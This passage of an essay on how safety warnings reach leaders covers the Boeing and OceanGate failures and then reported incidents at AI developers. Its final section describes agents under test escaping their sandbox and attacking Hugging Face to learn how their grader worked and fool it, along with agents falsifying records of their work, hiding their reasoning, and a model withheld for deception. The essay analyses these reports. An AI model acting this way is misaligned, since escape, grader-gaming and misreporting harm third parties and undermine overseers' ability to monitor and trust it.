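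For two decades few such claims got far. Then a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three customers and closed its factories for months. According to Mondaq, the shareholders alleged that the company had learned of increasingly severe food safety failings before the outbreak, and there was no record that the board had ever discussed them. Managers reported to the board on operations in general and decided whether to include food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. As JD Supra summarises the ruling, the Caremark duty would be "a chimera" if reporting could depend on managers' discretion where compliance is "essential and mission critical". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court reinstated the claims without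 deciding whether they were true.

Under *Marchand*, directors of the company that builds the helicopter must make an effort to hear about flight safety, for instance by requiring managers to report on it and setting a regular time to discuss it. They need not know the temperature of a bearing. At every earlier step, the bearing problem went up only if somebody thought it worth passing on, and *Marchand* removes that choice at the last step, to the board.

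### What people at Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing first designed it to act only at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and made it more powerful. A faulty reading set MCAS off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

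In its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives traced who had known what. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In late 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS.

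Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over manuals and training. Early in 2016 he asked the agency to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. That November he found out in a simulator that MCAS now worked at low speed, and messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change.

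Michael Teal, the programme's chief engineer, had the authority to change the design and approved the 2016 change. He told the committee that he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor, and that technical leaders well below him dealt with that level of detail. This dependence, slow pilot response and the wider operating range of MCAS together explain much of what happened on both flights. In 2017 Boeing engineers also discovered that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft, and they deferred the fix to a later software update. Boeing has said that its senior leaders heard about this only after the Lion Air crash.

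One warning did reach an executive, but it was about conditions at the 737 factory, not MCAS. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, testified that in June 2018 he urged the programme's general manager to halt production because tired staff were making mistakes, and that production went on. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to the chief executive, and then to the board, with the same concern.

### The first shareholder suit

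Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, so any money they won would go to Boeing. Normally the board decides whether a company sues. Shareholders can sue without its approval only by showing that too many of its members could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The decisive argument in these suits therefore comes before any trial and depends largely on documents the shareholders have obtained from the company.

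In September 2021 Zurn let the case against the directors go ahead. According to the documents, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. The directors' first joint discussion after the Lion Air crash was an optional telephone call more than three weeks later. Zurn allowed the shareholders to argue both that the board had no system for hearing about safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash.

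The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) reports that it was one of the largest settlements in a suit of this kind. Boeing also agreed to have a board committee for aerospace safety, a safety organisation reporting to that committee and to the chief engineer, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chair and chief executive.

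### A board with plenty of reports

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. The failure was in manufacturing rather than design, but it tested the reporting system Boeing had set up after a design failure. Shareholders sued again, and the rulings in the two cases describe very different boards.

| | 2021 ruling, on the years of the two crashes | 2026 ruling, mainly on 2022 to early 2024 |
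|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | At least 23 meetings by July 2024 |
| Safety at full board meetings | Not a regular subject | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports of serious incidents | No rule requiring them | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| First discussion after the accident | Optional call after three weeks | Committee meeting within a day |
| Result | Case went ahead, then settled | Case dismissed |

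The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the panel had no bolts. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets, and workers had removed four bolts to open the panel and replace the rivets. Nobody there that day had experience of opening such a panel. The workers closed it without putting the bolts back, recording the work or having an inspector check it. The NTSB called the errors a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues", and an FAA audit after the accident alleged 97 rule breaches at Boeing and Spirit.

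Managers had told the directors about Spirit's defects, the inexperienced workforce that Boeing had hired after the pandemic, and poor record-keeping, and the accident involved all three. These warnings look more damning in hindsight than they would have in December 2023. The shareholders' complaint covered seven such subjects, and some of them, like debris left inside aircraft, had nothing to do with the missing bolts. A director trying to guess which three would combine would have had 35 possible combinations.

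The important detail about record-keeping seems not to have reached Boeing's directors. The annual compliance reports to directors for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the shareholders could not show that directors knew what these were about. Prosecutors later wrote that the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removing parts, which workers broke when they left no record of the bolts. Directors might have learned of the problem if they had asked what the letters concerned.

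Directors knew more about another problem, in which employees wrongly certified a manufacturing step as complete. They learned from the 2023 report that these errors had been steady since 2021 and that countermeasures had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". The report also described the countermeasures at length, including new training, simpler instructions and better data. Zurn took this to mean that managers were actively dealing with the risk, so the directors had no clear reason to intervene. Another reader could conclude that three years of remedies had not worked.

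Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. She wrote that the reports were at most yellow flags, and that punishing directors for receiving them would turn good practice into evidence of disloyalty. Boeing's lawyers had argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". That is a fair legal argument, since directors would otherwise reduce their legal risk by receiving fewer reports. It is less reassuring as a description of a warning system, because a board that sees the same warning every quarter cannot tell from it which quarter is the dangerous one.

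The reports had some effect. In December 2022 managers rated staffing, quality and the supply chain as yellow or red risks to the 737's production rate, and postponed the target dates by months. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment to support Spirit.

### Managers and staff see different companies

Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture after the MAX crashes, and the FAA published the expert panel's findings in February 2024. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Staff doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had adopted a formal safety management system, but its procedures kept changing and confused employees, especially at worksites.

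The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf. The company had changed their reporting lines to make interference harder, but managers could still influence their pay and their ranking for layoffs. The panel did most of its work before the door panel blew off, so hindsight is less of a problem than in most accident inquiries.

In December 2023 managers told the board's safety committee that employees had filed fewer reports than in 2022 through Speak Up, the company's channel for safety concerns. As with any hotline count, the fall may reflect less trust rather than fewer problems. The panel's interviews make a loss of trust more plausible, though they don't prove it. Directors who relied on committee slides would have needed to talk to people in the factory to find out. The committee sent members there two weeks after the accident.

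### OceanGate's chief executive hears the warning

OceanGate was a small private company in Washington state that took passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,800 metres down, for $250,000 each. Its submersible, Titan, had a hull made partly of carbon fibre. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive and co-founder.

Warnings at OceanGate passed through almost no layers of management. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, sent Rush and other managers an inspection report on Titan. He objected that nobody had scanned the finished hull for flaws, and that the window's maker had rated it for only 1,300 metres. Rush discussed the report with him and then dismissed him. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and they settled later that year.

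The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) held two weeks of hearings, at which Lochridge testified, and published its report in August 2025. Investigators concluded that Titan's design, certification, maintenance and inspection were all inadequate, and described a "toxic workplace culture" and "intimidation tactics" (Bahgat, 2025, *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*). *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush heard repeated warnings about the danger and ignored them. He had never let an independent body review the vessel, although such reviews are standard practice. He also claimed design and testing partnerships with Boeing and NASA that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds ‘glaring disparities’ in safety protocols*.

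Rush rode in the submersible himself, which suggests he disbelieved the warnings rather than hid a danger he accepted. The usual reasons for the "deaf effect" did not apply, because Lochridge was an experienced submariner whose job involved Titan's safety.

The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) describes a different failure, in which OceanGate had data on the hull's condition but misread it. Titan carried sensors that measured strain and listened for cracking, and Rush promoted them as a safeguard. There were very loud noises at the end of dive 80, in 2022. *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (Ladkin, 2025) describes them as clear signs that the hull's layers were separating. The company kept diving. It then stored Titan outdoors over a Canadian winter, which may have made the damage worse. The hull failed on dive 88. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*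 (Fatimah, 2025) reports the NTSB's finding that OceanGate was unaware of the damage.

In 2018 Rush rejected an accurate warning, and by 2023 the company didn't recognise one. The two failures are probably connected, since people who had seen a senior colleague lose his job over an inspection report had a reason not to write one themselves. Nobody can know whether Lochridge would have read the data from dive 80 correctly if he had still worked there.

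### Did not hear or would not hear

Before 2019 Boeing's directors had no regular way of hearing about aircraft safety. They might or might not have acted on the sensor problem, but the documents contain no sign that anyone told them about it before the first crash. The remedy is a committee, a fixed place for safety on the agenda and a rule about what managers must report. Replacing the directors would have achieved little, because their successors would have heard no more than they did.

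OceanGate needed somebody who could stop a dive without Rush's consent, such as a regulator, a certifying body or a board prepared to remove him. A hotline, risk register or safety committee that answered to Rush would have brought him more warnings to reject. The Maritime Executive reports that the Coast Guard identified a need for proper corporate governance as well as better regulation. The Coast Guard also criticised the workplace safety agency's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint in 2018 as a missed chance for the government to step in. Its 17 recommendations, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, aim to strengthen oversight of submersibles, improve coordination between agencies and reduce gaps in international policy.

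Neither company fits its label perfectly. If Pierson's account is accurate, a Boeing executive heard a warning about the factory and carried on. Even a company that knows which problem it has can easily choose the remedy for the other, because new reporting rules are much easier to introduce than a person with the power to overrule the chief executive. After 2019 Boeing partly did both, requiring reports and separating the jobs of chair and chief executive, but its Starliner programme still accepted unresolved thruster risks.

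### What a court file can prove

The 2021 ruling's description of Boeing's board is based on the shareholders' allegations, not on findings of fact. At that stage, a judge takes their specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour to decide whether the case should proceed. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

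Disclosure also covers only what somebody wrote down. If a director had telephoned the chief engineer about safety every week and kept no notes, the record would look the same as if he had never called. Zurn held in 2021 that it was reasonable to infer that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist" (quoted in Weil, 2021). That inference is sensible despite the gap, because Boeing had every reason to hand over any minutes it had of safety discussions.

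Shareholders can't fill the gaps by questioning witnesses. In the second suit, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), Zurn ruled that they had to rely on the company's books and records until they survived the motion to dismiss. They obtained years of board papers and spent 95 pages of their complaint on them. But board papers show only what reached the board, so on their own they can't show what engineers lower down had written that was left out.

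In 2026, Zurn ruled only that the shareholders had not made a plausible case for bad faith, not that Boeing's oversight had worked. She left out the whistleblowers' accounts of retaliation because the complaint did not claim that directors knew of them. In a separate suit about Boeing's public statements on safety, an appeals court decertified the shareholder class, partly because the shareholders could not show how to calculate damages for the whole class, according to ch-aviation. That decision has no bearing on whether the statements were true.

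Accident investigators can test wreckage, interview staff and reach conclusions about causes, so the NTSB's account of the missing bolts is much firmer than anything in the shareholder suits. But their conclusions about people may never be challenged in court. The Coast Guard's board concluded that Rush, who was dead and could not respond, "exhibited negligence", and it would have referred the case to the Justice Department if he had lived, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

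### The paperwork objection

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that internal compliance systems may do little to prevent misconduct and may serve largely to make a company look compliant and reduce its liability. On this view, directors can meet their Caremark duty by having a committee and extensive records, whether or not these improve safety.

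Some of the advice law firms give clients supports her. After the 2021 ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) told directors that, for litigation purposes, documenting their oversight in a form they could show to shareholders was perhaps even more important than the oversight itself. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to record, as it happens, how they engage with each risk. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, also stress the value of such records in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*.

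The 2026 ruling may create a worse incentive. A director becomes liable by knowingly ignoring a specific, obvious problem, so a summary that mentions "letters of investigation" without giving their subject protects both the manager who wrote it and the director who reads it. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats the decision as narrowing directors' exposure to liability.

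There are good reasons to set a high bar for holding directors liable. Judges see only the companies where something went wrong, so if they could hold directors liable for every risk that later materialised, hindsight would decide most cases. Sensible people might then refuse to join the boards of companies that make dangerous things. The paperwork also has some value, because a board that has to minute a discussion of aircraft safety at every meeting will probably hold one. Boeing's directors met within a day of the 2024 accident and visited the factory within a fortnight, a clear change from the earlier optional telephone call.

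But the duty works best against directors who have arranged not to be told about risks. It puts much less pressure on directors who receive plenty of information but don't ask what it means. It could hardly have influenced Rush, who had read the warning and still got into the submersible.

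## Incident reports, leaked emails and testimony from AI developers

Outsiders know a good deal about Boeing and OceanGate because courts and accident investigators could demand documents. Much less evidence of that kind exists on frontier AI developers. The public record on them comes mostly from reports the companies wrote about themselves, emails that employees showed to journalists, statements by people who had just lost their jobs, and testimony in a lawsuit about something else. Most of it concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

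### Six weeks of signs before an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in an isolated environment, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to show their full ability. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and had access to parts of its systems from 11 to 13 July. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI learned only a week later that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

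In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed the attack to an unusual combination of test tasks that may have had no solution, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages between agents that should have been working separately. Its staff had seen signs of this well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Incident-response leaders still did not know in early July |
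| 27 June | On-call staff traced an automatic alert to agents in a hacking test that were using such a board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found signs of an intruder in a shared internal service | Closed the gaps they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had announced an attack | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
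| 19–20 July | Investigators of a new alert connected OpenAI's agents with the attack | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the staff on call investigated and correctly identified what was going on, but they saw no need to stop the test. The usual explanations for lost warnings don't fit this case very well. One innocent explanation may be that probing a network looks like normal behaviour for a model in a hacking test. NASA's booster managers similarly did not log burnt O-rings as anomalies because they had come to expect them.

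People noticed the outage at once, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. On-call staff had identified a message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. Without knowing this history, the responders treated the outage as a break-in. They removed the intruder's access, blocked the route it had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These repairs were sensible but did not address why the models kept trying to get out, and on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents were on the internet again.

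Sharing the earlier sightings might not have prevented the attack. The people who knew about the message board on 27 June let the test continue, and the leaders might have agreed with them. But a leader who knew that agents had been reaching the internet since May would have had a much stronger reason to delay the restart than one who thought a single security hole had caused a single outage.

Much of the evidence was also in writing. The agents write out their reasoning in what is known as a chain of thought, and some wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and declined to join in. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read such text, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be somewhat optimistic,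 since OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the retrospective review. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

The two documents differ on how far the company was at fault. In the technical report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, they "should have", and OpenAI adds that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stated more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

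### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to the company. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days there and studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board and that 700 of them later joined the attack.

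The investigation did not cover the missed warnings. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out the company's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned remedies. The account of who knew what therefore comes only from OpenAI. It is fairly believable where it embarrasses the company, but nobody independent has checked whether it is complete.

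OpenAI's summary describes attempts to look up solutions as a main cause of the incident. METR, an outside organisation that was allowed to study this question, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. A similar outside review of the emails and chat messages from late May to 7 July might also change the explanation of the reporting failure.

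METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledged that it was aware while drafting that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions. Investigators with legal powers have less need to worry about that. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

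### Who can stop a test, and how fast

OpenAI has promised new rules for responding to alerts. Its monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

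OpenAI's new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue a test, so doubt should now be enough to stop one. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, felt they had to prove that a booster would fail, and the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had to show that they needed them. The alert on 27 June was not false, so the new rule would have required the responders to pause the test if the alert had counted as severe.

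A simple calculation shows why a company might want such a rule. Suppose that pausing a test loses one day of work, and that a breach the pause would have prevented loses sixty. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 60. An on-call engineer who will have to explain the lost day to annoyed colleagues is likely to require a much higher chance than that before stopping anything. The July attack caused substantial delays, since OpenAI paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August.

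The rule still depends on somebody deciding which alerts are severe. OpenAI gives the breach of a critical security boundary as an example, but in August it was still developing its severity levels. Until those levels are clear, a duty engineer has much the same discretion as the team lead who decides whether to pass on the report of a hot bearing. OpenAI also said that it would clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. Clarifying who approves a restart may matter most, because the decision to resume testing on 7 July was in effect a go/no-go review, and the people responsible for it did not know about the two earlier sightings.

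By late September, OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had got through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review had found other unauthorised access that had gone undetected. This time, people who could stop the work heard of the failure, and the company paused training of its most advanced models.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents like OpenAI's, in which models under test left their environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

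### Warnings answered with a release date

The technical report covers warnings about what the agents were doing, but some employees had also warned about the testing itself. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman published on 29 September 2026. A longer reprint in DT Next, under the same title, reports that the executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

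The executives read the emails and replied, so "ignored" is not quite the right word, but they carried on despite the warnings. More reporting channels would not have helped these two employees, who had already reached the people with the power to act.

In the reporters' account, the executives replied by appealing to the release date. They may have had a reasonable argument, since testing is itself a safety measure and a company that delays its tests takes longer to find out what its models can do. But the tests were the dangerous activity, and a helicopter company would not normally excuse an unsafe test rig just because the rig exists to make helicopters safer.

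The emails are stronger evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation, because the reporters saw the messages, but weaker than a court exhibit, because the public has neither the full text nor the dates. The employees spoke anonymously, and The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's own report supports the substance of the emails, because it confirms that the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong. However, a complaint about too little monitoring would look like foresight after almost any security failure, and nobody has published the warnings from the same months that turned out to be mistaken.

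OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that the company needed to move faster on security and said it had slowed some development.

Employees also told the reporters that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If so, a warning could reach Brockman and Stuckey without reaching Altman, who is accountable for the company. Delegation is normal in a large company, but it makes the chief executive depend on others to pass on criticism of their own decisions.

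People outside OpenAI also had trouble with the official route. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats, but the report sat in the company's bug bounty programme. It reached the right engineers only after Wardle contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly, all of whom responded well. As with the hotline data, the existence of a channel is little evidence that anybody reads the reports.

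Complaints about release dates at OpenAI go back at least to May 2024, when it launched its GPT-4o model. Three anonymous employees told The Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests to meet the launch date, and one said that it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Ayag reports in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* that OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff.

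### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI and the researchers agree on little else.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives three former employees' accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni wrote that the company told him on the exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access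 to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote in a statement that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the requests the three had made in an open letter to the board and the safety committees, including continued work with outside researchers, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

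Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers have an obvious interest in saying they were punished for being honest. Both accounts may also be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work.

The people still at OpenAI may not know much more than the three who were dismissed, and they will decide whether to report the next problem. Wang and the others warned that the dismissals were already discouraging former colleagues. That would fit the interviews with MBA students, some of whom had learned from what happened to others to keep quiet. The risk is greatest for staff who work with outsiders, because explaining a design risk to an independent investigator usually means discussing confidential details. If OpenAI had given written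 reasons, the three, and perhaps their colleagues, would have known the limit on what they could share.

There is still a strong case for strict rules, because AI models are valuable targets for thieves and critics have often complained that OpenAI's security is too loose. One of these critics, OpenAI manager Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo after a hacker broke into the company's systems, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo, while one outlet reported that the reason was an alleged leak to journalists (both cited in Fortune, 2024). A company can't protect its secrets if safety staff are exempt from the rules, but after two disputes of this kind an employee could reasonably wonder how OpenAI applies them.

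### What OpenAI's directors and executives heard

Most sworn evidence about OpenAI comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Musk, a co-founder, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, so witnesses discussed safety only in passing.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified about a planned model release in 2023. She said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go before the internal safety board. When she checked with the top lawyer, the two accounts did not match. A false claim that another department has already approved something is an effective way to stop a review, whether it is a lie or a misunderstanding, because everyone else feels free to stop asking. Checking the claim took little effort, since one conversation with the lawyer was enough to show that something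 was wrong.

Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, has said that she learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview built on technology it already sold, so its managers may not have thought directors needed to hear about it, but it became one of the fastest-growing products in history. If managers decide which releases are important enough to mention, the board will miss the ones whose importance they misjudge. Boeing's board had a similar gap before 2019, when no rule required managers to report to it on aircraft safety.

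The jury found for OpenAI, but it was deciding Musk's claims, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati or Toner remembered these events correctly. Murati also said that safety had not been her main concern about Altman. Similarly, a law firm's review, whose conclusions OpenAI published in 2024, found that the board had not briefly removed Altman in November 2023 over product safety. Murati's testimony is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders were hiding dangers, but better evidence that an executive could get a wrong answer about whether a safety review was necessary. It is more convincing on that point because she was not trying to make safety the issue.

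### A model that "felt" off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and published its account of the decision to release it in early May.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test in its release process that specifically measured flattery. Its managers chose to rely on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

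Invented figures show how the good test results could mislead. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw in behaviour. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. The standard tests look good for 90% of the sound updates and 80% of the flawed ones, because none of them checks for this kind of flaw. The testers' unease multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4, while the good results lower them only slightly, by a factor of 0.89. Together they raise the odds from 1:19 to about 3.6:19, a probability of 16%. A manager who treated the test results as strong evidence and the unease as a matter of taste would be mistaken, because the unease is much stronger evidence than the results.

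The user trial was misleading about this flaw. People tend to like flattery, so a manager should have expected a model that flattered too much to score well.

Like the gearbox engineer with three hot runs and a guess about the oil, the testers had a real observation but no measurement, and they were arguing against people who had charts. OpenAI promised afterwards to let such impressions block a launch even when the numbers looked good. That promise is hard to keep because testers will also feel uneasy about many sound updates. In the example, five out of six updates that made testers uneasy but did well on the standard tests would be sound.

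In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not tell users what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was an improvement in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority. The testers were looking for the flaw and had a standard to judge the model against. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the July attack, so the decision doesn't show what it would have done under less scrutiny.

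### Warnings that the leaders share

By November 2026 staff were worrying less about individual tests than about whether to build the next models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew of the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful new models. Some employees thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others thought they should stop training new ones. Employees feared executives would put profit first, and several said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks.

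Two dozen sources can show that a debate exists, but not how many people are on each side. An open letter from July calling for slower development is a better measure, because more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it.

This concern very likely reached company leaders. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written about slowing the most advanced work. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose job is to make models behave as their developers intend, wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. These leaders may understand the danger well and still disagree with their staff about what to do. A company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors, which could explain why leaders call for limits on the whole industry.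 Employees also reasonably suspect that money plays a part, and public statements can't show which motive is stronger.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July attack supports this. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review held only before launch would not have covered it.

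### How an AI model differs from a gearbox

An engineer can measure a bearing's temperature and compare it with a limit based on the properties of steel and oil. An AI developer has no physical prototype and sets most of its limits itself. It can run thousands of tests on a model in a day, far more than a test rig allows, but the results mainly cover behaviour that somebody thought to test. A warning is therefore more likely to begin as an impression, like the testers' unease about GPT-4o, and is less likely to reach leaders if the organisation wants evidence before passing concerns up.

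AI developers also work much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, followed it with two more models within weeks and was planning GPT-6.1 Astra for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). News of the Ajax vibration problem took eleven months to get from the test track to the minister. At one release a month, a developer would release eleven models before a warning that slow arrived. Even quarterly reports, which are normal for British government projects, could miss two launches. Frequent releases also make it easier to leave a flaw for the next version, and harder to argue for holding a model back when its replacement is already in testing.

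Some flaws appear only once a model is in use. Millions of people ask a chatbot things that no tester thought of, and agents that behaved acceptably alone behaved differently when they encountered one another. Developers can, however, withdraw a model quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days, whereas the maker of forty finished helicopters would have to rebuild them. This makes it more reasonable to release a chatbot despite some doubts than to fly a helicopter despite them. Quick withdrawal helps much less with an agent that can break into other companies' systems, because it doesn't undo the break-in.

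The records of an AI model's behaviour are unusually detailed but not always accurate. Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. METR found that in about 7% of the records it examined from the July tests, an agent had falsified part of what it had done. These cases were small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic marking, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones.

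## AI developers' written rules for raising risks, and outside assessments of them

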